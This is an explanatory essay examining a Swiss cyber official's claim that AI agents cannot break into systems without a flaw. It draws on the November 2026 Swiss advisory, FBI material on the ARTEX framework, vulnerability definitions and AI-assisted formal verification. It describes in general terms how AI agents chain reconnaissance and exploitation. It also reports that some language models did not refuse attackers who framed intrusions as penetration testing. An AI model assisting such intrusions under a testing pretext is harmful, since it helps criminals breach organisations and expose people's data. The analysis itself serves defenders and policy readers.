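# The Swiss cyber chief's claim that AI agents cannot break into a system without a flaw

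## What Florian Schütz said and what it was meant to show

In late November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first cyberattacks in which attackers used AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a network scanner or a command line. Florian Schütz, director of the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (the Swiss NCSC), discussed the attacks with the public broadcaster SRF and said, "If there is no vulnerability, even an AI agent cannot get into a system." A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software, settings, procedures or people's habits that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do.

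Schütz made the remark as part of an argument that, because AI speeds up attacks on existing weaknesses, the people who run computer systems should remove those weaknesses faster. Judging this argument requires separating three easily confused questions: whether a flaw existed, whether anyone knew of it, and whether the defender could have removed it in time.

### The interview

The full sentence appears in English in *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, which dates the interview to the evening of Wednesday 25 November. Constantin's *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Switzerland confirms first attacks with AI agents* (2026) date it to Thursday the 26th. Wednesday is more likely. Cedar News' *Fünf bestätigte Fälle* (2026), an aggregator's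 repost under SRF's headline, has a time stamp equivalent to 7:15 on Thursday morning in Switzerland, so SRF's report was out by then. An interview at dawn on Thursday would also fit, but Thursday is more probably the day the story spread.

SRF broadcasts in German, so the English sentence is presumably a translation, and YAC News does not print an original. The German wording matters a little because there are two common words for what Schütz was talking about. *Schwachstelle* ("weak point") covers almost anything, while *Sicherheitslücke* ("security gap") suggests a software bug. Only the wider sense fits what his own agency had published the day before, which listed both guessable passwords and software flaws among the ways into a system.

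That agency is the Swiss federal government's competence centre for cybersecurity and the first point of contact for businesses, public services, schools and the public. Its German name is Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit (BACS), so some English reports call it the Federal Office for Cybersecurity. It became a federal office on 1 January 2024, when it moved from the finance department to the defence department, according to The Swiss Times' *Cyber fraud reports have almost doubled* (2024). Since 1 April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, have had to report cyberattacks to it, while other companies can report voluntarily, according to the Swiss NCSC's *press releases*. The victims in November included both critical infrastructure operators and other companies. Schütz spoke of five confirmed cases, and Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen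 zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) put the number of institutions attacked at ten by 2 December.

### The advisory of 24 November

Schütz was commenting on *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory the Swiss NCSC had published on Tuesday 24 November. In it, the agency calls the attackers' software "agentic offensive frameworks". These frameworks use AI agents that search for weaknesses, choose attack tools, judge the results, and plan and execute the next step on their own.

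Security specialists use the same software for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The agency names two of these tools, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, YAC News reports, and wrote in October that it was for learning and authorised testing.

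The agency says the agents exploit, "for example", standard or easily guessed passwords, and known vulnerabilities in software or in systems connected to the internet. A known vulnerability is one that somebody has publicly described, usually under a number in the international CVE catalogue, and it often has a fix. The German version, BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, also has "beispielsweise" ("for example"), so the list is not exhaustive. The list describes what tools of this kind do and is not a finding about the Swiss break-ins.

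The news coverage left out both qualifications. YAC News wrote that the agents had used weak passwords and known flaws "in the Swiss cases", then noted a few lines later that the agency had not disclosed which vulnerabilities the intruders exploited. Only the second statement is accurate. Nobody outside the agency can tell from the advisory alone whether all the Swiss intrusions began with a flaw that was already public.

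Most of the advisory is about speed. The agents can often find a vulnerable system and break into it in a fraction of the time a person would take. When a defence stops them, they can switch to another known method of attack. Organisations therefore have less time to notice and respond. The agency concludes that AI is "greatly increasing the speed of common attack methods".

It adds that the number of such agents reachable over the internet has almost doubled since October 2026, and takes this as a sign that they are spreading. This is the document's weakest claim. As YAC News points out, the agency published neither the count nor how it was measured, and the figure covers tools, not the attackers using them or the break-ins they achieve. The missing count matters because a rise from forty to eighty would be less alarming than one from four thousand to eight thousand.

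### An example: the VPN gateway

A small company's staff might sometimes work from home and connect through a VPN gateway, a device at the edge of the office network that checks a user's name and password and then opens an encrypted connection to the systems inside. The gateway has to be reachable from the internet for them to use it, so it is part of the company's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider can try to get in.

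This gateway's software has a bug that lets a specially built request skip the login. The maker released a patch (an update that removes the flaw) two months ago, but nobody at the company has installed it. The gateway also has an account called "test", left over from when the technician set it up, that still has the password "Summer2024".

The bug and the password are both vulnerabilities, but only the bug is a known vulnerability in the technical sense, with a public description and a CVE number. Nobody needs to write up the password. An exploit is the code or the steps that turn a flaw into access. For the bug, it is the specially built request, and for the password, it is a program that tries a few thousand common passwords.

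An AI agent might scan a range of internet addresses and find the login page. From the page it works out the maker and the software version, looks up the flaws published for that version, finds or writes an exploit, and sends it. If a filter in front of the gateway rejects the request, the agent might read the error, give up on the bug, try passwords instead, and get in with the "test" account. The security researcher Thorsten Holz describes this loop as "plan, act, observe, correct" in the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*. A competent human intruder could carry out every step, but might spend an afternoon on this one company, and so has time to attack only a limited number of them.

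Now suppose the company has installed every patch, deleted the "test" account and required multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password. The gateway's software has another bug, which its maker doesn't know about. If an attacker finds and uses that bug, it is a zero-day, meaning a flaw that is unknown to the maker, or has no fix yet, when attackers first use it. The attacker has still come in through a flaw, even though the company neglected nothing.

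The three questions get different answers in each version of the story:

| What is wrong with the gateway | Did a flaw exist? | Did anyone know of it? | Could the company have removed it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug with a two-month-old patch | Yes | Yes, it was public | Yes |
| "test" account with a guessable password | Yes | Perhaps the technician | Yes, on any day |
| Bug made public in the morning, attack at noon | Yes | Yes, for a few hours | Only if a patch existed and somebody installed it at once |
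| Zero-day | Yes | Only the attacker | No, short of taking the gateway offline |

Schütz's sentence concerns the first of these questions, where the answer never changes. The practical disputes are about the other two.

The neglected patch, at least, has a real example. BACS reported that attackers using Akira, a strain of ransomware (software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays), became more active in Switzerland in the second half of 2025. Attacks on devices from SonicWall, a maker of firewalls and VPN gateways, contributed a good deal to this increase. The attacks used a flaw from 2024, and some of those affected had not consistently followed SonicWall's instructions for correcting it.

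### The argument in three steps

The agency did not lay out its reasoning as a numbered argument. Pieced together from the interview and the advisory, it runs as follows.

1. To get into a system an attacker needs a flaw, and this holds for an AI agent as much as for a person. (Schütz, to SRF.)
2. AI agents mainly speed up common methods of attacking flaws that are already there. (The advisory's description of the tools.)
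3. So defenders should remove known weaknesses sooner and expose fewer systems to the internet. (The advisory's recommendations.)

The first step is that a system must have a flaw for an agent to break in. Schütz did not say that the flaw must be known, or that the defender must have had a chance to fix it. His claim would still hold if an agent discovered a new bug in the gateway and used it to get in.

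His agency, the Swiss NCSC, knew that AI can find flaws. Its *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), an assessment of 1 May, had called advanced models powerful tools that help security researchers identify vulnerabilities quickly, and warned that others could misuse them to develop malware. The Max Planck Society likewise reports that AI agents have found numerous flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, which the makers then patched. Patches cover only the flaws that somebody has found and reported, so the quotation should not be read as a promise that a company with all its patches installed is safe.

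Step two is a different kind of claim, an observation about how attackers work at present. The Swiss agency is not alone in making it. According to Radar Digital, its British namesake published an alert on the same day that identified the main change as the speed, persistence and low cost of attacks, and not necessarily new techniques. According to a text on the website of the Bundesanwaltschaft, the Swiss federal prosecutor's office, AI is accelerating existing trends and lowering the barrier to attack without fundamentally altering cybersecurity. These official assessments agree, but they have little published data behind them. "Mainly" is also a gloss, since the Swiss agency wrote that AI speeds up common methods and did not say what share of AI-assisted attacks uses them.

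The third step depends on the second. Schütz's sentence alone implies that a system without any flaws would be safe, which doesn't help anyone running a real system. Advice to deal first with the *known* weaknesses makes sense only if those are the ones attackers use. The advice to act "sooner" also depends on the second step. A patch installed after three weeks protects the small company's gateway from a human intruder who takes a month to get to it, but not from an agent that gets there in a day. If attackers' agents came to rely mostly on flaws that nobody else had found, the first step would still be true, but the advice would be much less useful.

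The agency gives six recommendations, three of which would close the openings in the gateway story. It advises organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and restrict who can reach the rest, to install critical patches for internet-facing systems within 24 hours, and to protect every internal service that is reachable from outside with MFA or passkeys (logins that use a cryptographic key stored on a device instead of a password). A fourth recommendation, regular penetration testing, helps organisations find their own weaknesses before somebody else does.

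The remaining two measures apply after a break-in. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access rights it needs, so that an intruder who takes over one account gains little. Monitoring for unusual behaviour and data volumes helps the defender notice an intruder. Both measures would have little point if the agency expected its clients' systems to end up without flaws, and both are useful against a zero-day, which no patch can stop. In this respect, the written advice is more cautious than what Schütz told SRF.

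Schütz was emphasising neglected basics well before the AI agents. In May 2024, four months after the agency became a federal office, he presented its new strategy and told the SRF radio programme "Info 3" that "a lot of incidents are far too simple", The Swiss Times reported. His example was systems that their owners do not update when a security gap appears. He put the agency's focus on prevention. He also said in the interview that a case like that of Xplain, an IT company from which hackers had obtained sensitive data, would happen again, and that nobody could predict when.

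## Reasoning from definitions: could the claim be false?

The claim that not even an AI agent can get into a system without a vulnerability implies that every break-in requires a flaw. A single break-in without one would refute it. Whether such a break-in is possible depends on what counts as a flaw, and the official definitions differ.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects eighteen definitions from government publications, many of which differ by only a few words. The usual one is a "weakness in an information system, system security procedures, internal controls, or implementation" that a threat source could exploit or trigger. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), an internet standards document (RFC 4949), defines a vulnerability as any weak point in how people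 design, build or run a system that would let somebody break its security policy. ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for the international standards on managing information security, defines it as a weakness of an asset or control that one or more threats can exploit.

All three definitions are broad, covering rules, controls and daily operation as well as software. An intruder who gets in has done something that the owner's security policy forbids, and something about the system, the rules or the staff allowed it. On a broad definition, whatever allowed the break-in is a weakness, because the intruder was able to exploit it. No break-in could therefore be a counterexample, which makes the claim true by definition, or very nearly so.

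Two definitions in NIST's list go further still: "a condition that enables a threat event to occur" and "the inability to withstand adversity". Under the second, Schütz is in effect saying that a system able to withstand attacks will withstand them.

A statement of this kind can still be useful, because it reminds investigators that there is a flaw to find after a break-in and corrects the impression that AI agents can get through sound defences. But it isn't evidence about AI, since it was just as true of human hackers in 1985.

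NIST's list also includes a narrow definition: "an error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" that permits or causes unintended behaviour. According to the same entry, CVE numbers are a common way of listing such flaws. Under this definition, anyone can test the claim by checking whether each break-in used a software bug, and some did not.

Third, the claim could be false if a weakness must be known to count as a vulnerability. A definition that NIST takes from a glossary for US national security systems begins "A known weakness". If "known" means known to the defender or the public, a zero-day is not a vulnerability when attackers first use it, and every zero-day attack refutes Schütz's claim. The drafters probably put little weight on the word, since NIST traces a nearly identical wording without it to the same glossary. Still, it is easy to make the mistake of counting only known weaknesses,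 for example by taking "no vulnerability" to mean "nothing on our list of missing patches".

### Four hard cases

Even after the small company installs every patch on its VPN gateway and deletes the "test" account, it might not yet have switched on multi-factor authentication.

An employee uses the same password for the gateway and for an online shop. Criminals steal the shop's customer list, try the password at the gateway and get in. The gateway's software worked as its maker intended, accepting the right name with the right password. On the narrow reading there was no flaw, so the break-in makes the claim false. On the broad reading there were two flaws, a login that asks only for a password and an employee who reused one.

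The same reasoning applies to the deceived help desk. A caller pretends to be an employee with a new phone, gives a date of birth, and persuades the help desk to reset the login. The weakness is a procedure that lets staff hand over an account based on a fact strangers can look up, even though the software has no bug.

The two readings differ less when the weakness is a broken cipher. WEP was an early method of encrypting Wi-Fi traffic, and Shirey notes that researchers found several faults in its design. A router that follows the WEP standard exactly contains no programming mistake, yet somebody parked outside can work out the key. The narrow definition covers this only if a faithful implementation of a bad design counts as a "flaw in software". The broad definitions clearly cover it, since Shirey's three types of flaw are those in design or specification, in implementation, and in operation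 and management. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws, likewise says that vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase.

WEP's weakness was in the standard from the day it was published, before anyone had worked out how to exploit it. A careful owner who followed the standard could not have fixed the weakness without replacing WEP.

The most awkward case is a bribed administrator who has every right to create accounts and creates one for a criminal. A defender of the broad reading can answer that the internal controls were weak because they didn't require a second person's approval. But a criminal can bribe two people. An organisation has to trust somebody, and if trust is a weakness, every organisation with staff has a vulnerability it can never remove. Schütz's claim is then true, but its condition, "if there is no vulnerability", is never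 met. If reasonable trust is not a flaw, the bribed administrator is a counterexample even on a fairly broad definition.

Planted code is a weaker counterexample to the claim, because it can count as a flaw. InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability*, a collection of definitions from a research project on digital records, includes one that covers weaknesses somebody inserted on purpose, such as a Trojan horse (a program with a hidden harmful function).

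Schütz is right on the broad reading, which fits his agency's advisory, but on that reading he is saying very little. Listeners may accept the claim in its broad sense and then apply it in the narrow one, concluding that an agent can't get in because they have installed all the patches. That conclusion is wrong, since an agent could still get in with a stolen password.

### How often does "no vulnerability" hold?

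The claim applies only to systems without a flaw, so its practical value depends on how common such systems are. A short calculation suggests that they may not be common in an organisation of any size.

Call the number of services that an organisation exposes to the internet n, and the chance that any one of them has an exploitable flaw p. The chance that a given service is free of such flaws is 1 − p. If the services are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are free of flaws is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one flaw is whatever remains:

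1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 services and a 0.5% chance for each, (0.995)^200 is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one exploitable flaw is about 63%. The 0.5% is an illustration and not a measurement. Other values give other results:

| Exposed services | 0.1% chance each | 0.5% chance each | 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

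When p is small, the chance of at least one flaw depends roughly on the product of p and the number of services. Taking half of the 200 services off the internet lowers that chance from 63% to 39%, and so does halving the chance of a flaw in each. This arithmetic underlies the Swiss NCSC's advice to expose fewer systems as well as patch them.

It also shows how speed alone can produce more break-ins, without any new kind of flaw. An intruder who has time to examine only ten of the 200 services, picked at random, has about a 5% chance of examining at least one flawed service. An agent that examines all 200 on the same network has a 63% chance.

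The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that a flaw in one service doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another. In real networks, many services run the same software and are looked after by the same few people. At the extreme, all 200 services are identical copies, so either all of them have the flaw or none do. The chance of at least one flaw is then only 0.5%, but when it happens, all 200 are open at once. If the company runs twenty different products in ten copies each, the chance is about 10%. The average number of flawed services is one in all these cases, but flaws are more likely to occur together when services share software.

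Shared habits have a similar effect. Suppose half of all companies are careful, with a 0.1% chance of a flaw per service, and half are careless, with a 0.9% chance. The average is still 0.5%, but with 200 services, a careful company has an 18% chance of at least one flaw and a careless one 84%, which averages to 51%. Without any assumption about how the services relate, the chance of at least one flaw in 200 services at 0.5% each could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. It would reach 100% only if there were always exactly one flaw. Realistic departures from independence mostly put the figure below 63%.

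A broad definition of a flaw raises the probability again, because n then has to include everyone who can be deceived or bribed and every procedure that can go wrong. Adding 300 employees to the 200 services, each with the same 0.5% chance of being a weakness, brings the chance of at least one weakness to about 92%. Broadening the definition therefore makes Schütz's claim harder to refute, but the claim then reassures fewer organisations.

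### Are flaws few enough to use up?

The chance that each service has a flaw isn't fixed, because developers find and fix flaws. Their work should eventually remove all or nearly all the flaws from a program with only a moderate number, but it may make little difference if the number is enormous.

In 2014, the security researcher Dan Geer and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued about whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". Geer proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and then publish them all, so that makers could fix them and the flaws attackers had stockpiled would lose their value. He recognised that the plan makes sense only if flaws are sparse, because removing one is progress if there are six but not if there are six thousand. Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful, and concluded that two groups searching the same software would mostly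 find different ones.

If all the flaws in a program were equally easy to find and its developers had fixed 70 of the original 100, there would be a 70% chance that they had already fixed a flaw an attacker found independently. If they had fixed 70 of 10,000, the chance would be 0.7%. In practice, as Schneier also pointed out, some flaws are easier to find than others, so defenders and attackers are more likely than this to find the same easy ones. Fixing the easy flaws can therefore be worthwhile even when the total is very large.

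Existing measurements cover few programs. In the 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. A constant rate would be expected if the software had so many flaws that removing some did not noticeably reduce the number left. Rescorla saw no convincing decline in the rate for versions of Windows NT, Solaris and FreeBSD, but did see one for a version of Red Hat Linux, where other factors made the result less clear.

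Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, answered with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They collected the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005. For each one, they searched the source code's history for the version that introduced it and the date it was repaired. This let them track a fixed set, the 87 flaws already present in the first version they studied.

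Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models tried, each describing how faults run out, fitted the data acceptably. According to that model, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which implies that roughly forty remained. So the number of remaining flaws was shrinking, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people found had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years after the version's release.

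This is decent evidence that flaws in a given body of code can run low, but it has limits, most of which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge. The number of reports depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are. Nobody recorded either, so a fall in reports could mean that searchers had lost interest. Some patches fixed several flaws but had to be counted as one, which may have made the decline look steeper. Ozment and Schechter also chose OpenBSD because it was a favourable case. They reasoned that if even its flaws showed no sign of running out, those of less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. A positive result doesn't carry over to other software in the same way.

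Meanwhile, 53 of the 140 flaws came in with code that the developers added or changed after the first version. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study of OpenBSD to 22 years and added nine years of the browser Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

AI now searches for flaws too, which neither side of the dispute had in mind. Anthropic has reported that one of its models found 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those the model had rated most serious, and 90.6% were real. This is consistent with the view that flaws are plentiful, at least across software as a whole. It also weakens the estimate that people had found two thirds of OpenBSD's old flaws, because that estimate was extrapolated from what people were finding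 at the time.

The two views can be reconciled. A program that rarely changes can slowly run out of flaws, but a company that uses hundreds of programs and updates them every month receives new flaws faster than it can fix them. Schütz's condition is more about the company than the single program, so finding and fixing flaws one by one is unlikely to get anybody to "no vulnerability".

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

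Searching can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. Formal verification comes closer by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. A specification states the property, and a model describes how the program and the machine it runs on behave. The proof shows that the program, as modeled, meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

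Suppose a program receives a message that begins with a number, L, giving the message's length. The program rejects the message if L is greater than 64, and otherwise copies L bytes into a space of 64 bytes. A tester tries 10, 64 and 65, and the program handles each correctly. A proof must show that L is between 0 and 64 whenever copying begins. The program's check guarantees the upper limit but not the lower one, so the proof fails. A message with L = −1 would pass the check, and many copying routines would treat −1 as a very large number and write far beyond the space. Once the programmer adds a check that rejects negative values of L, the proof succeeds for every message, including those the tester didn't try.

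The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small innermost part of an operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe it as about 8,700 lines of C code with a machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. Few software makers could afford that much work for a product that changes every month. The original proof, from 2009, still assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

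AI has made proofs less work to produce, because language models can write them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that made-up output does less harm here than elsewhere, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem presented proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that other programs use (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

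Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned each test into a general statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote proofs for 239 such tests, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology news site OpenNET, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a reserved space, as in the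 −1 example) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

These proofs are a real advance over testing, but they don't establish that 123 libraries have no flaws. They cover only the parts of each library that the tests call. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time, has all its code in a single file, and runs on a model of a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledged that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor types in ordinary computers and phones, and load the code in separate pieces (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Where Claude had to repair a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired version and not to the copies already in use.

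Leip, who works for the security company Zellic, announced a comparable proof for a complete program on x86 and also published its assumptions. These include a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. Intruders interfere from outside, so a reader of any such proof has to check whether the attack in question falls within its assumptions.

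The property matters as much as the assumptions. The property "does not crash" doesn't cover logic bugs, in which a program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing, such as letting in a user whose account the company has closed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. To rule them out, somebody has to write down the correct behaviour.

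A Google DeepMind team did this for Signal, a widely used protocol for encrypted messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified compiled code, showing that the handshake keeps its keys secret and that the protocol authenticates its users. A proof checker goes through the 6.5 million lines of proof, so no person needs to read them, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description on which the proofs depend.

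A mistake in those trusted lines can make a flawless proof worthless, as an example from Tolmach and Klaus shows. Researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false piece of algebra into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) The system's translation restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. A checker would correctly accept such a proof, because the fault lies in the statement. This can happen with software too. In one set of tests that Tolmach and Klaus cite, leading AI models wrote descriptions of real programs that were almost always grammatical but scored only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are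 still needed, but the examples don't depend on that.

Formal verification can therefore prove that a system lacks the flaws its specification excludes, provided the machine behaves like its model. If the maker of the company's VPN gateway proved that no message could crash it or bypass the login, an AI agent looking for such a bug would not find one. The gateway would still accept the username "test" and the password "Summer2024", because its specification requires it to open a connection when the name and password are correct.

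## Incident reports: how attackers using AI agents got in

The Swiss break-ins that prompted Schütz's remark provide little evidence on whether attackers with AI agents mostly use weak passwords, missing patches or flaws that nobody has seen before. The Swiss NCSC gave four different counts of the attacks in two weeks and has not disclosed which flaws the intruders used.

### The Swiss counts

In its advisory of 24 November, the agency wrote that attackers had compromised the victim's systems in every attack it knew of, but it did not give the number of attacks. The next morning, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) reported this as a success rate of 100%, which could have been based on two or three cases.

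A day or two later, Schütz told SRF about five confirmed cases, in four of which the attackers had got in. Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, according to YAC News. Cedar News adds that attackers had also hacked small and medium-sized companies, which reported the incidents voluntarily. Ticinonews' *Attacchi con l'IA, l'esperto* (2026) also reports that four of the five attacks succeeded, and says water and electricity were among the targets. The latter is probably a misunderstanding, because the Cedar News repost mentions electricity and water suppliers only as examples of critical infrastructure. Schütz said that the attacks had caused no large outages and that it was unclear who the attackers were.

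By 2 December the total was ten institutions in four sectors, with three successful attacks. According to Netzwoche, attackers targeted six cantonal authorities (the cantons are Switzerland's member states) and got into one. They also got into an IT service provider and an educational institution, but failed to get into two financial companies.

On 7 December, Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) put the total at twelve reports, all about critical infrastructure. It describes the same ten attacks and one more successful attack, in the postal sector. Security researchers carried out the postal attack legally under a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders for finding its flaws. That makes eleven cases, so one report remains unexplained.

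| Date | What the agency counted | Total | Attackers got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Attacks it knew of | Not given | All |
| 25 or 26 November | Confirmed cases, some reported voluntarily by small companies | 5 | 4 |
| 2 December | Institutions in four sectors | 10 | 3 |
| 7 December | Reports about critical infrastructure | 12 | 4 of the 11 described, including the paid test |

The number of successes fell from four to three within a week, so the agency cannot have simply added new cases to one list. It has not explained the difference. The most likely explanation is that the December figures leave out the small companies. The agency may instead have counted the paid test among the four successes in November and excluded it later, or withdrawn a case after a closer look. "Critical infrastructure" is a broad term here, since the Swiss duty to report cyberattacks extends to universities,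 public authorities and banks.

The success rates of 100%, 80% and 30% are not a trend, because they describe different kinds of victim and probably reflect different kinds of reporting. Before a problem is widely known, an organisation usually reports an attack because something has gone wrong. After 24 November the tools were in the news, and the agency was giving operators of critical infrastructure technical signs for recognising them. An IT department could then look through its records, find a failed attempt, and report it. Five of the six cantonal cases were failed attempts of this sort. Better defences or clumsier attackers would also have lowered the success rate, and the published numbers are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

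Operators of critical infrastructure filed 200 mandatory reports of cyberattacks of all kinds in the first half of 2026, or about 33 a month, according to YAC News. A dozen reports involving AI agents within a few weeks is a noticeable but not overwhelming addition to that. Schütz told SRF he did not expect an "apocalypse" of attacks.

The agency has not disclosed which tools the intruders used, or how it established that AI agents were involved. It presumably has some basis for saying so, given the technical signs it shares with operators, but outsiders cannot check it. Only one victim has described what happened, so for most of the Swiss cases it is not publicly known whether anyone was aware of the flaw beforehand.

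### The university in Lugano

The Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) announced on 19 November that outsiders had accessed data on one of its servers. They had exploited a flaw in the software behind its online forms, which the university used for some job applications, scholarship requests and surveys, according to Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026). The server held people's answers and the documents they had attached.

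The next day the university's operating director, Alan Valnegri, called it "a new-generation attack, the fruit of AI agents". In Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), he said that such agents watch the network continuously for vulnerabilities and had found a flaw in one of the university's programs. Staff noticed the intrusion because it left traces in the form system and disrupted it. The university warned roughly 8,000 users. Valnegri considers identity theft the greatest danger for them, since someone with their documents could apply to a bank or a public office in their name.

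It is unclear whether the flaw was already known. The university's statement, as the newspaper reported it, does not name the product or mention a patch, and Valnegri spoke only of "a flaw". If the university had fallen behind on updates, it could have removed the flaw by installing them, but it could have done little about a zero-day. Valnegri said that the university keeps its surveillance systems continuously up to date, but those systems watch for attacks, and their being up to date does not show that the form software was too.

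The evidence that the attacker used AI is also weak. Valnegri told SRF that the system logs pointed to an automated attack because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. That is good evidence of automation, but programs without AI have copied thousands of files at once for decades. An AI agent may well have found the flaw, chosen the method and run the copying program, but the simultaneous access alone doesn't show that.

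Speed may not have mattered much in Lugano, although the Swiss agency regards it as the main danger. According to the newspaper's first report, the outsiders had access between 9 and 17 November. According to its second, the thefts happened on those two days. Either way, eight days separate the first access from the last, enough time for a human intruder to copy the same files by hand.

### ARTEX and its copies

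Much more is public about ARTEX, one of the two tools the Swiss advisory names. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, describes how it works. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the program divides the job among several specialised agents, which turn it into commands and run them with little further help. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it connects to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The most common models on the attackers' installations that investigators examined were the Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap and showed no sign of refusing when an attacker presented the job as penetration testing.

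The FBI dates the tool's release on GitHub to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August. Criminals were using it by August at the latest. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then other people had copied and modified the code, and there was a paid version called ARTEX PRO. In early November the security company Censys counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. Some surely belong to legitimate testers or curious people, but the count shows that the withdrawal achieved little.

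AI agents mostly do work that attackers would otherwise need people to do. The FBI writes that people with minimal technical skill can run several complex intrusions at the same time, and that small groups can now work on a scale they could not manage before. Marco Carrera, a security expert at the Swiss company Tinext, told Ticinonews that an attack costs far less than when it took a team of experienced hackers, because one agent looks over the systems exposed to the internet, another searches them for flaws and a third attacks.

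The alert also contains the most detailed public list of the ways in. In general terms, ARTEX users got in through:

- weak administrator passwords, passwords that developers had left readable in the code of a web page, and stolen or leaked logins;
- services that did not check who was using them, including some that asked for no login at all;
- web applications that mistook text typed by a visitor for a command;
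- accounts and connections belonging to a supplier or partner whom the victim trusted.

Specialists have known about and taught all these kinds of weakness for years. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that, after its Dallas office posted the alert on social media, the FBI explained that criminals and state actors were using AI "to run familiar techniques at machine speed". The FBI's statement is close to what the Swiss agency wrote, and it is the best official support for the second step of Schütz's argument, that AI mainly speeds up common attacks on existing weaknesses.

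However, a flaw of a familiar kind may still be unknown in a particular system. According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems at the edges of an organisation, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and old services that nobody has switched off. Many companies have such systems custom-built. Suppose the small company with the VPN gateway paid a local programmer to build a page where suppliers can look up their invoices. The page shows any invoice to anyone who changes the number in the web address. Textbooks on web security warn of this mistake, but this instance has no CVE number, public description or patch, and neither the programmer nor the company knows about it.

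Strictly speaking, an attack on the invoice page would be a zero-day attack, because the software's maker didn't know about the flaw. Specialists rarely use the term for one-off software, however, and unlike a hidden bug in a browser, this flaw would have shown up in an ordinary test of the page. The company could therefore have found and removed it in time. The FBI's list suggests that unknown but easily found flaws like this are common in ARTEX attacks, and advice to install patches promptly does not address them.

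### How fast, and how anyone can tell

Some ARTEX intrusions went from the first look at a target to administrator access in under three hours. The FBI does not say how many were this fast or how long an intrusion typically takes. It describes the tool's traffic as noisy and liable to set off alarms, but an attack that begins at one in the morning could be over by four, before anybody sees the alarms and responds.

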